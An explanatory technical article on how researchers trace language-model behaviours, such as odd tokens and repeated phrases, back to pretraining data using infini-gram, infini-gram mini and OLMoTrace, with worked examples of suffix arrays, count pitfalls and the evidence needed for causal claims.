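# Tracing token effects in language models to pretraining data with n-gram indexes

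## What it means to trace a token effect to training data

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. It does this using billions of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over trillions of words of existing text, so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. When a finished model reacts oddly to a particular word or keeps producing a particular phrase, it is natural to suspect something in the training text. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes infini-gram, a search engine that lets anyone search 5 trillion tokens of open text. Working out what a match proves is harder than running the search, and requires some vocabulary first.

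### Tokens, embeddings and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which a separate program called the tokenizer cuts from the text. A common way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding. As the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture describes it, the procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Given the words "low", "lower" and "lowest", it might join l and o first, then lo and w, making "low" a single token after two rounds. On real text, common words end up as one token each and rare words stay in several pieces.

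Developers fix the tokenizer before training starts, and they don't have to build it from the training text. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a tokenizer derived from one of OpenAI's (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). A vocabulary can therefore include tokens that hardly ever appear in the training data.

For each token the model stores a list of numbers, its embedding, often thousands of numbers long. When the token turns up in the input, the model looks up that list and passes it through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. At the top the model has a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary $V$, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

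$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

During pretraining, the loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the next-token probability, the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the average loss. A token's embedding gets most of its useful adjustment from passages that contain the token, so the embedding of a token that almost never occurs can stay close to its initial value.

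### Stages and slices

Liu distinguishes three stages of training. Pretraining uses by far the most text. Open pretraining sets typically hold between 3 and 15 trillion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl, an archive of monthly web snapshots, with smaller amounts from code sites, academic papers, books, news, forums and encyclopedias. Mid-training continues on a smaller, higher-quality mixture with a shrinking learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper that documents the data behind the earlier OLMo 2 models, this stage is meant to improve targeted skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards some of them.

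Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 100 billion of mid-training text, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to teach it to handle long documents. Mid-training adds less than 2 per cent to the total, but it comes late, and Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the effect of data can depend on the stage of training at which it is used.

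A slice is a part of the pretraining corpus with one origin or type, such as all the code, all of Wikipedia, or the posts from one forum. Slices differ enormously in size. Developers may repeat some of them during training, so a slice's share of the collected text may differ from its share of the text the model was trained on.

### Three token effects

A token effect is any measurable feature of a model's internals or output that depends on a particular token or string, such as an odd embedding. Suppose a username appeared so often in the text used to build a tokenizer that it became a single token, but hardly appeared in the text used to train the model. Training would then barely shape the token's embedding, and the model may misread the username or fail to repeat it.

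A token effect can also be a repeated phrase. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) investigated the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". It seems to have begun when two papers from the 1950s were digitised and the software ran two columns together. Decades later it appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When the researchers gave models snippets of the original papers, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the term, but the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3.5 gave the term 2.2 times the probability of its next candidate. The researchers compared public information about the models' datasets and named Common Crawl as the most likely source. This inference is reasonable but fairly weak, because GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, and the comparison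 cannot separate the effect of size from that of training data.

A token effect can also come from an attention head. If "Mrs Abernathy" has appeared once in a passage and "Mrs" appears again, some heads attend to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and so raise the probability of "Abernathy". These heads copy whatever token followed the earlier occurrence, so they didn't learn the name from any single document, but some kinds of training text may have contributed more than others to forming them.

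Tracing an effect to a slice of the training data is useful mostly because it determines what a developer can do about the effect. A developer who knows that an unwanted phrase comes from one slice can clean or drop that slice for the next model, and can expect other models trained on it to have the same fault. Without that knowledge, the developer is left with less precise remedies, such as keyword filters. Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter against "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

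A token effect may also have no source in any particular slice of the pretraining data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word, which would be unlikely if the model had picked up a general habit from the internet. OpenAI staff then compared outputs from reinforcement learning and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, and some of the model's own answers containing "goblin" had been included in later training data. An index of any large pretraining corpus would have shown many uses of the word, but not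 the reward scores or model outputs behind these findings.

### One phrase and three claims

In an invented example, a model given the words "as patient as a" continues with "brass heron" about a third of the time. Someone searches its pretraining corpus and finds "as patient as a brass heron" 1,200 times, 1,150 of them in the archive of one role-playing forum. Saying that the model got the phrase from the forum combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

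Occurrence is the claim that the phrase is in the training data. Testing it requires searching the text the model was trained on for the exact phrase and checking the documents that match. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, define the test as a function that equals 1 if a span of the output appears word for word in a source and 0 otherwise. They point out that the result does not depend on the model, since the same documents would match if a different model produced the same words. Matlin and colleagues accordingly class tracing verbatim matches as "descriptive evidence".

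Even this modest claim can be wrong. The 1,150 forum hits could all be one member's signature, printed under every post, and so be repeated exposures to a single source. Duplication on that scale is common. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) found in *What's in My Big Data?* that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus, were duplicates. If the searched corpus is only a substitute for the real training data, a hit shows only that the phrase appeared on the web, and a miss is even less informative.

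Association is the claim that the effect gets stronger as the phrase becomes more frequent in the training data. The brass heron alone cannot show this, because a single item cannot reveal a trend. A researcher would need several hundred similes, some common in the corpus, some rare and some absent, chosen without regard to what the model produces. The researcher would then check whether the model's probability for each simile's ending rises with the simile's count, allowing for how common its individual words are in general. To test the role of the forum, the researcher would also check whether counts from the forum predict the model's probabilities better than counts from the rest of the corpus. Elazar and colleagues cite a study of this type by Razeghi and colleagues, who found a high correlation between how often a term occurs and how well models reason with it from a few examples.

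Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, call such studies observational, which means that something else in the corpus could explain the effect. A corpus with many brass herons probably also contains a lot of forum fiction, and the other elaborate similes in that fiction might be the cause. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) makes the point precise with artificial languages, where a simple random machine generates each training corpus. Researchers can select corpora that happen to have a property, or impose the property on corpora from all the machines alike. Selection favours the machines that tend to produce the property, so a model's score on selected corpora reflects the machine as well as the property. Imposing the property removes that link, and the difference between the average scores under the two methods measures the bias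 from selection.

Text has a causal influence on an effect if removing the text would change the effect. Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data, where a larger change means a stronger relationship. The evidence therefore has to come from comparing the model with a version trained on different text, or from a credible estimate of that comparison. Suppose the original model gives "brass" a probability of 0.30 after "as patient as a". If a model trained without the forum gives it 0.02, the forum was responsible for nearly all of the effect. If the figure is 0.28, the forum hardly mattered even though it contained the phrase, perhaps because the 50 copies elsewhere were enough. A fall to 0.12 would also count as a causal effect, since the definition does not require the text to be the only cause or the behaviour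 to vanish.

The answer also depends on whether one measures a change in the loss or a change in the output, which Worledge and colleagues treat separately. If the probability of "brass" falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the loss on it rises by about 0.4, but "brass" may still be the model's most likely next word, in which case a user would notice nothing.

Training text can also have a causal influence on a model's use of a phrase without containing that phrase. Thousands of posts about clockwork birds and patient machines could make "brass heron" more probable even if none of them contained the exact phrase, and an exact search for it would miss them all.

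### Training with and without the slice

The test that would settle the matter is simple to state. Train the same model from the same starting weights, with the same settings and the remaining text in the same order, once with the slice and once without it. Then compare. If $f$ is the measured effect, $\theta$ the weights after training on everything and $\theta_{-S}$ the weights after training without slice $S$, the quantity of interest is

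$$\Delta_S = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta_{-S})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over repeated runs. The average is necessary because training does not repeat exactly. Nadkarni and colleagues reran the same portion of OLMo 2's pretraining, from the same state and on the same ordered data, and got different results each time, which they put down to noise from spreading the work over many GPUs. They therefore ran every condition three or five times. A careful version also tracks items that have nothing to do with herons. If the model without the forum is worse at everything, its lower probability for "brass" says little about the phrase.

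To test the effect of a slice of training data, one can remove it and train on less text, replace it with other text, or keep it and give it slightly less weight. Matlin and colleagues treat these as separate counterfactual questions, and an answer to one does not carry over to the others. Nadkarni and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document where the key terms of certain factual questions occurred together, which was 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. Removing that much text also changes the frequencies of other tokens and the balance of subjects. An edit of a few tokens, however, may be too small to have any visible effect.

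The test is too expensive to run in most cases. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. About nine of those days were spent on post-training, which a test of a pretraining slice could skip. Without it, five runs with the forum and five without would still cost more than $20 million to test one slice on one model. Outsiders cannot run the test on most commercial models because the companies publish neither the data nor the weights.

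To avoid retraining a large model from scratch, researchers use small models, or they restart a larger one from a saved checkpoint and retrain a short stretch on edited text, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with OLMo 2. This shows the influence of the text in that stretch, but not what earlier text contributed. More often, researchers don't retrain at all. Infini-gram uses a sorted index called a suffix array to return a count in about 20 milliseconds, and its counts support claims of occurrence and association. Gradient methods such as influence functions try to measure causal influence directly by estimating how the loss on "brass heron" would change if a given document had counted for slightly more in training. Because the estimate is for a small change in a document's weight, it may not hold for deleting a whole forum. It also requires the model's weights and a separate gradient calculation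 for every candidate document, which takes a lot of computation over trillions of tokens. Worledge and colleagues describe a study that reduced this work by first ranking the documents with a keyword score and computing influence only for those near the top.

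## How infini-gram counts and finds text in trillions of tokens

Infini-gram sorts the corpus once, in advance, so that all the occurrences of any phrase sit next to each other. Counting a phrase then takes a few dozen disk reads. If a researcher instead read through the whole corpus to count each phrase, a study of several hundred similes would need several hundred passes over trillions of tokens.

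### Why a table of counts is too big

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. The traditional way to look up n-gram counts quickly is to store a table of every distinct n-gram in the corpus with its count. This is manageable for single tokens and pairs, but the table grows almost exponentially with n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes (TB). Most earlier tables stopped at n = 5, and many included only frequent n-grams. Such a table is little help with "as patient as a brass heron", which is longer than five tokens and may be rare.

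Storing a table for every length at once is infeasible. A stretch of text can start at any token of a document and end at any later one, so a document of $m$ tokens contains about $m^2/2$ stretches, and most long ones occur nowhere else. Liu and colleagues calculate that their 5 trillion tokens, in about 6 billion documents, contain at least 2 quadrillion distinct n-grams.

### Sorting a text by its suffixes

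Infini-gram uses a suffix array instead. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end, so a text has as many suffixes as it has positions. The suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, in the alphabetical order of the suffixes themselves. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the string "aabaca", where each letter stands for a token. With positions numbered from 0, the sorted suffixes are:

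| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | a |
| 1 | 0 | aabaca |
| 2 | 1 | abaca |
| 3 | 3 | aca |
| 4 | 2 | baca |
| 5 | 4 | ca |

The array is the middle column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The suffixes don't need to be stored, because each one can be read from the text using its starting position.

Every occurrence of "a" starts a suffix, and sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with "a" together. They take up ranks 0 to 3, so "a" occurs four times, at positions 5, 0, 1 and 3. Only the suffix at rank 2 begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once, at position 1. In general, the count of a string is the first rank after its segment minus the rank where the segment starts. That gives 4 − 0 = 4 for "a" and 3 − 2 = 1 for "ab".

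The engine finds the ends of a segment by binary search, much as a person looks up a word by opening a dictionary in the middle. To find where the "ab" segment starts, it first checks rank 3. The suffix there is "aca", which comes after "ab", so the segment can't start later than rank 3. Next it checks rank 1, "aabaca", which comes before "ab", so the segment must start after rank 1. The third and last check is rank 2, "abaca", which begins with "ab", so the segment starts there.

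Each step halves the remaining range, so doubling the text adds only one step, and an array with a trillion entries needs about 40. A step takes two disk reads, one for the entry in the array and one for the text at that position. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, a blog post by infini-gram's developer, puts the total for both ends of the segment at about 80 reads, because the two searches share most of their reads. The engine also fetches entries it might need up to three steps later. Liu and colleagues report that fetching ahead makes queries about five times faster.

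### What the index stores

The real index uses tokens instead of letters. One file, the token array, holds the whole corpus as a sequence of token numbers, with a special marker between documents. Each token takes two bytes, which is enough for a vocabulary of about 65,000. A second file holds the suffix array, with one five-byte pointer for every token. The index therefore needs 7 bytes per token, or about 10 TB for the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama. This is roughly a third of the size of the 5-gram table, and the index can count n-grams of any length.

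Building the suffix array requires constantly jumping around in the text, so the token array has to fit in the computer's working memory. If it doesn't, infini-gram splits the corpus into shards, sorts each one separately, and adds up their counts at query time. Infini-gram's guide *Indexing Custom Datasets* recommends at most 0.4 tokens per shard for each byte of memory. At that limit, a machine with 512 gibibytes can handle shards of about 220 billion tokens, so the Pile, an open corpus of 383 billion tokens, needs two. Liu and colleagues built the suffix array for RedPajama in about 48 hours on a single machine with 128 processors.

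An index can be split into shards because the counts from each shard can be added together. Counts from separate corpora can also be added, as long as the corpora share no documents and their indexes use the same tokenizer. Someone with an index of a corpus and an index of one part of it can subtract the part's count from the whole to get the count for the remainder, without building another index.

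Counts from different indexes can be added only if the corpora share no documents, which is easy to overlook. C4, a collection of filtered web pages, has its own infini-gram index with 364,868,892 documents, and RedPajama includes a C4 part with the same number of documents. Adding the two indexes' counts would almost certainly count every match in C4 twice.

The index stays on disk during use, and queries need no GPU. In tests on RedPajama, Liu and colleagues took an average of 9 milliseconds to count the occurrences of a single token, and 19 milliseconds for a string of either five or a thousand tokens. Length makes so little difference because comparing two strings is much faster than fetching a block of data from the disk.

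The entries in the segment are pointers into the text, so they also give the location of every match. Another small file records where each document begins. The engine uses it to retrieve the document around a match, along with its source or web address if the index includes it. In one of the paper's examples, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times in a trillion-token corpus, and the next token is "Approach" every time.

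### The ∞-gram estimate

That example suggests how to turn counts into predictions. Divide the number of times a context occurs with a given next token by the number of times the context occurs at all, and the result is an estimated probability for that token. For "Approach" it is 42/42, or 1. A conventional n-gram model does this with a fixed amount of context, usually the last four tokens. Infini-gram can count a context of any length, so it uses the longest one that occurs in the corpus. Liu and colleagues call this the ∞-gram estimate:

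$$P_\infty(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1}) = \frac{\mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-(n-1):i-1}\,w_i)}{\mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-(n-1):i-1})}$$

$$n = \max\{\,n' \in [1, i] : \mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-(n'-1):i-1}) > 0\,\}$$

Here $w_{1:i-1}$ is all the text before position $i$, and $\mathrm{cnt}$ is the number of times a string occurs in the corpus. The second line is the backoff rule, under which the engine starts with the whole context and drops tokens from the left until what remains occurs at least once. If nothing matches, the context is empty and the estimate is the token's overall frequency.

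Infini-gram's *Python Package*, the documentation for running the engine locally, gives an example that uses the Pile's small validation set to estimate the probability of "processing" after "I love natural language". Neither that string nor "love natural language" occurs in the set, so the engine backs off to "natural language", which occurs 257 times. "Processing" follows it 76 times, so the estimate is 76/257, or about 0.30.

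Older n-gram models usually back off by shortening the context until they find it followed by the candidate next token. Different candidates can therefore use contexts of different lengths, and their probabilities need a correction to add up to one. Infini-gram chooses the length based only on the context, so every candidate uses the same length and the probabilities add up to one without a correction. However, many tokens, including ordinary ones, get a probability of exactly zero because they never followed that context in the data.

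An ∞-gram estimate can also be based on very little text. If the longest matching context occurs only once in the corpus, the token that follows it there gets a probability of 1. The context's count is therefore as important as the estimate, and infini-gram returns both. Liu and colleagues found a median n of 7 on human-written test text, so the longest match was typically about six tokens long. Measuring how closely a language model's predictions agree with these estimates requires experiments on the model.

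### Queries that can mislead

Anyone can query infini-gram through a free web API, which had answered more than 700 million queries by July 2025. Users can count a string, retrieve matching documents, and get either the probability of a given next token or the full next-token distribution, using a fixed-length or ∞-gram context. The count of a single string is always exact for the index queried, and most mistakes come from misunderstanding what the engine counted.

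The engine first converts the query into tokens, and it finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries. According to Infini-gram's documentation, *API Endpoint*, a search for "a" therefore counts the token for the word "a" with a space before it, not every letter "a". For the same reason, a search for "brass heron" can miss the phrase directly after a line break or an opening quotation mark, where there is no space before "brass" and the tokens may differ. Capital letters also change the tokens, so a careful count adds up the variants.

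Nearly all the public indexes use the Llama 2 tokenizer, so a researcher studying a single odd token from another model's vocabulary has to search for the sequence of Llama 2 tokens that spells the same string. The search counts every occurrence of the string, including some that the other model's tokenizer may have split differently, for instance where the string is part of a longer word. Someone who builds a private index can choose the tokenizer, but with two bytes per token the vocabulary can't exceed 65,535, and many recent models have larger ones. Tokengrams, another tool based on suffix arrays, indexes text that is already tokenized, so it is a natural choice when the developer has released the training data in that form.

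A query that joins two strings with AND counts only the places where they occur within 100 tokens of each other by default. Users can change this limit, up to a maximum of 1,000 tokens. In the Pile's validation set, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together 6 times at the default distance and 14 times at the maximum. These counts don't show how many documents contain both strings, since a long paper might mention one in its introduction and the other in its conclusion. The API applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual convention, so "A OR B AND C" means (A or B) and C.

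If one of the strings in an AND query has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random sample and scales up the result, and the error can be large. For "this" AND "that" in the Pile's validation set, the default setting gives an estimate of 982,128, about twice the exact count of 480,107. With samples of up to 500,000, the estimate is 430,527.

Sampling can also produce a zero for strings that do occur together. The documentation gives "birds AND oil" as an example. Suppose two words each occur 5 million times in a corpus and occur near each other 5,000 times. If the engine keeps an independent random 1% of each word's occurrences, each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. On average half a pair survives, so the result is zero about 60% of the time. If one pair survives, the engine scales it up to an estimate of 10,000. The engine marks such results as approximate, and a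 zero with that mark isn't evidence that the strings never occur together.

Next-token distributions have a similar limit, as the API examines at most 1,000 occurrences of the context. Estimates from very small samples can be inaccurate. In an example from the Python package's documentation, a limit of 10 gives "processing" a probability of 0.37 after "natural language", compared with the exact 0.30. If a fixed-length context never occurs, the API returns a probability of −1 to mark the answer as undefined, and a script that averages results without checking for this value will include it.

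### The corpora behind the public API

The API offers 13 indexes of 11 corpora. Two of the small corpora have a second index made with a different tokenizer. The figures below are for the Llama-2 tokenizer.

| Corpus | Documents | Tokens | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 3.16 billion | 4.61 trillion | Data from all training stages |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 3.16 billion | 4.61 trillion | Data from all training stages |
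| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 3.16 billion | 4.61 trillion | Data from all training stages |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 3.08 billion | 4.58 trillion | Pretraining data for OLMo 2 |
| DCLM-baseline | 2.95 billion | 4.34 trillion | Filtered web pages |
| Dolma v1.7 | 3.40 billion | 2.60 trillion | Mixed pretraining corpus |
| RedPajama | 931 million | 1.39 trillion | Open copy of the first LLaMA's data |
| Pile, training set | 211 million | 383 billion | Mixed corpus from 22 sources |
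| C4 | 365 million | 198 billion | Filtered web pages |
| Dolma v1.6, sample | 13 million | 9.2 billion | Small sample for testing |
| Pile, validation set | 215 thousand | 394 million | Text held out from the Pile |

The first three rows are the most useful for tracing because they cover the data for specific models that anyone can download. They also overlap almost entirely. The index for OLMo 2 32B Instruct consists of the 4.58 trillion tokens of OLMo-mix-1124 plus 35 billion tokens from mid-training and post-training. DCLM-baseline makes up 95% of OLMo-mix-1124, so five of the eleven corpora are mostly the same web pages, and finding a phrase in all five is hardly better evidence than finding it in one. The list has no index for the newer Olmo 3.

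The list of available indexes also changes. Infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) announced the withdrawal of the full Dolma v1.6 index just over a week after version 1.7 became available. Readers can repeat a published count only if the paper gives the index's exact name and the index is still available. Researchers who need a stable copy can download most of the larger indexes and run the engine themselves. At the quoted transfer price of about $0.09 per gigabyte, downloading RedPajama's 8.9-tebibyte index would cost roughly $900, excluding disks.

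### Infini-gram mini

Storing seven bytes per token is affordable for a single training corpus but not for the web. Common Crawl holds about a petabyte (1,000 TB) of text, and infini-gram's developer estimates that storing a suffix array for all of it in the cloud would cost $560,000 a month. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second engine that needs much less space. This engine uses an FM-index, a data structure commonly used in genetics to find short sequences in very long strings of DNA.

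The FM-index keeps a rearranged copy of the text and throws most of the suffix array away. Take "aabaca" again, with a marker # at the end that sorts before every letter. Next to each sorted suffix, write the letter that comes just before it in the text:

| Row | Suffix | Preceding letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | # | a |
| 1 | a# | c |
| 2 | aabaca# | # |
| 3 | abaca# | a |
| 4 | aca# | b |
| 5 | baca# | a |
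| 6 | ca# | a |

The right-hand column, "ac#abaa", is the Burrows–Wheeler transform of the text. It contains the same letters in a different order. To count a query, the engine needs only this column and the number of times each letter occurs. It works backwards from the last letter of the query, so to count "ab" it starts with "b". The text has one # and four a's, which sort before its only "b", so the suffix that begins with "b" is in row 5. The right-hand column shows that the letter before this suffix is "a", so "ab" occurs once.

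To extend the search to "aab", the engine needs the row of the suffix that starts at that "a". The nth "a" in the right-hand column belongs to the nth row whose suffix begins with "a". The "a" in row 5 is the third in its column, after those in rows 0 and 3, so its suffix is the third that begins with "a", which is in row 3. The letter before that suffix is again "a", so "aab" also occurs once. The same rule lets the engine step backwards through the entire text, so it doesn't need to store the text separately.

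To save more space, the engine compresses the right-hand column by giving common characters shorter codes, stored in a tree that still lets it quickly count how often a character occurs up to a given row. This alone reduces the text to about 26% of its original size. The engine also keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. When it needs the position of a match whose entry is missing, it steps backwards through the text until it reaches a row whose entry it has, and works out the position from there.

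The finished index is 44% the size of the raw text. For the Pile, that is 0.59 TB, according to Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*. The original infini-gram index of the same text is nearly five times as large, at about 2.7 TB. Xu and colleagues used this method to index 83 TB of text in 99 days on a single machine. The text consists of DCLM-baseline, the Pile and seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025.

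In return, infini-gram mini is slower, especially for long strings, because it takes a step for every byte of the query. In Liu's comparison on the Pile, infini-gram took about 13 milliseconds whatever the length of the query, while infini-gram mini took 106 milliseconds for a 10-byte string and 696 milliseconds for a 100-byte string. On DCLM-baseline, infini-gram mini took 25 seconds for a 1,000-byte query. It is also slow to retrieve text because it has to rebuild it one character at a time.

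Infini-gram mini also offers fewer kinds of query. It can count a string and retrieve matching documents, but it has no AND queries, because finding two strings near each other would require working out the position of every match. A clear advantage is that it works on characters and has no tokenizer. It can find part of a word, a fragment of code or an odd string from any model's vocabulary, whether the string follows a space or a line break. A search for "heron" will therefore also match inside "herons" and "heronry", but it won't match "Heron".

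### From counts to slices

The counts so far are for whole corpora, but tracing an effect to a slice requires separate counts for the slice and for everything else. One way to get them is by subtraction. A phrase's count in OLMo-mix-1124 minus its count in DCLM-baseline is its count in the other 234 billion tokens of OLMo 2's pretraining data. If the slices are in separate shards, a single query is enough, because the engine returns the matches shard by shard. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* uses shards this way to split one infini-gram mini search over 1.36 billion news articles into counts for each year.

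Otherwise, the researcher can retrieve the matching documents and sort them by their recorded source. For a common phrase, a random sample is enough, as long as the researcher accounts for sampling error when reporting the result. If 60 of 100 sampled matches come from one forum, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%.

Suppose, then, that the invented phrase "counted the stairs in Latin" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus of a trillion tokens. An archive of amateur fiction makes up 10 billion of those tokens and contains the phrase 600 times. The other 990 billion tokens contain it 400 times. Two figures describe this. The archive's share is the fraction of all occurrences that are in the archive:

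$$\text{share} = \frac{600}{600 + 400} = 60\%$$

The rate is the number of occurrences per billion tokens:

$$\text{rate in the archive} = \frac{600}{10} = 60 \qquad \text{rate elsewhere} = \frac{400}{990} \approx 0.4$$

The archive has 1% of the corpus's tokens but 60% of the phrase's occurrences, so the phrase is about 150 times as frequent there as in the rest of the corpus.

Counts from bodies of text that differ in size need to be compared as rates. Infini-gram mini finds "University of Washington" 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline and 893,632 times in the Common Crawl snapshot for January 2025, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. But DCLM-baseline has 16.7 TB of text and the snapshot has 9.1 TB, so the ratio per terabyte is about 2 to 1. Both rates must also use the same unit, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. The Dolma v1.6 sample has 9.2 billion tokens with the Llama-2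 tokenizer and 8.0 billion with OLMo's, so a rate per billion tokens could differ by 14% between two indexes of identical text.

For a next-token effect, counting the opening of the phrase as well often helps. Suppose "counted the stairs in" occurs 2,000 times in the archive and 40,000 times elsewhere, and "Latin" follows it 30% of the time in the archive, 1% elsewhere and 2.4% overall. If a model gives "Latin" a probability close to 30% after those words, its prediction resembles the archive more than the corpus as a whole. This is more specific evidence than the share or the rate, though it is still an association.

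The archive's causal effect on the model's tendency to use the phrase can differ greatly from its 60% share of the occurrences. Suppose a model learns the phrase fully after 300 occurrences, and not at all before that. It could then learn the phrase from either the 600 occurrences in the archive or the 400 in the rest of the corpus, so removing either part alone would have no effect. If the threshold were 500 instead, the 400 occurrences outside the archive would be too few, and removing the archive would eliminate the entire effect. Real models don't have such sharp thresholds, but the extra effect of each occurrence may well shrink as occurrences accumulate, in which case a source's share of the occurrences need not match its share of the effect.

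A high rate is even weaker evidence of influence, because it doesn't reflect how much text the slice contains. A single blog with 10 million tokens and 6 occurrences of the phrase would have a rate of 600 per billion, ten times that of the archive. But it would supply only 6 of the 1,000 occurrences, and a model trained without the blog would most likely behave the same way. The rate does show where a phrase is typical, so it is a good guide for choosing which slice to remove first in a retraining test.

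## OLMoTrace and the sources of a model's sentences

OLMoTrace takes a model's whole answer, finds the stretches that occur word for word in the model's training data, and displays documents that contain them. With Infini-gram, the user has to choose which phrase to count, and someone with a long answer usually doesn't know which phrases are worth looking up. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models, announced OLMoTrace in April 2025 in *Going beyond open data*. Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe how the tool works in *OLMoTrace* (2025) and call it the first system to trace outputs to several trillion tokens of training data in real time.

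### The text it searches

The tool needs a model's full training data, so it launched with three of Ai2's own models: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct. For the largest of them it searches 4.6 trillion tokens:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |
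| Total | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion |

The mid-training row leaves out sources already in the pretraining data. Post-training text makes up about one token in 2,900, but it matters in two of the published examples below.

Ai2 has since extended the tool to Olmo 3. Its November 2025 announcement of Olmo 3 uses Olmo 3-Think (32B), a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, as the example. Olmo 3.1 followed on 12 December 2025. Its announcement directs users to the same web Playground but doesn't mention tracing for the new models. An index for Olmo 3 would cover most of their training text, since Olmo 3.1 Think is Olmo 3 Think after 21 more days of reinforcement learning on the same dataset. But an index of the datasets would not include the answers that the model produced and was rewarded for during those 21 days.

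### Finding the matching spans

OLMoTrace first splits the answer into tokens and looks for maximal matching spans. A maximal matching span is a run of consecutive tokens in the answer that occurs at least once in the training data. It can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, begin or end in the middle of a word, or be part of a longer span that also meets these conditions. The rule about sentences is for display. Because of it, if a model copied a whole paragraph, OLMoTrace would show a series of sentence-length matches.

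An answer of $L$ tokens contains about $L^2/2$ spans, but at most one maximal span can start at each token. If two matching spans start at the same token, the shorter one is part of the longer one. The tool therefore only needs to find the longest match starting at each token, which takes one lookup per token in the sorted suffix array.

OLMoTrace does this lookup with FIND, infini-gram's basic operation, which returns the segment of the suffix array where a string occurs. The query is all the text from the starting point to the end of the answer. The training data almost never contains such a long string, so the segment is usually empty, but FIND still returns the position where the string would go in the sorted order. Suffixes with the same opening are next to each other in that order, so the longest match must be with one of the two suffixes neighbouring that position. For example, if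 any suffixes begin with "ab", a query that begins with "ab" will land inside that group or right next to it.

Suppose the corpus is the string "aabaca" from the previous section, and the model's answer is "cabb". The sorted suffixes of the corpus are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca.

| Rest of the answer | Neighbours in the sorted list | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| cabb | ca, then the end of the list | ca |
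| abb | abaca and aca | ab |
| bb | baca and ca | b |
| b | occurs in full | b |

A single pass then removes every match that ends no later than the one before it. The "b" found from "bb" is the end of "ab", so the pass removes it. The maximal spans are "ca", "ab" and the final "b".

The saving is large. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* compares three ways to process an answer of about 450 tokens:

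| Method | Lookups | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test every span | about 101,000 | about 20 minutes (estimate) |
| Earlier search | 900, one after another | 18 seconds (estimate) |
| One lookup per starting point | 450, in parallel | 4.5 seconds (measured) |

The earlier search relies on the fact that if a short span doesn't occur, neither does any longer span that contains it. Infini-gram's developer had used this search for the Creativity Index, a measure of how much of a text's wording already exists elsewhere. The search needs few lookups, but each depends on the result of the one before, so they can't run at the same time.

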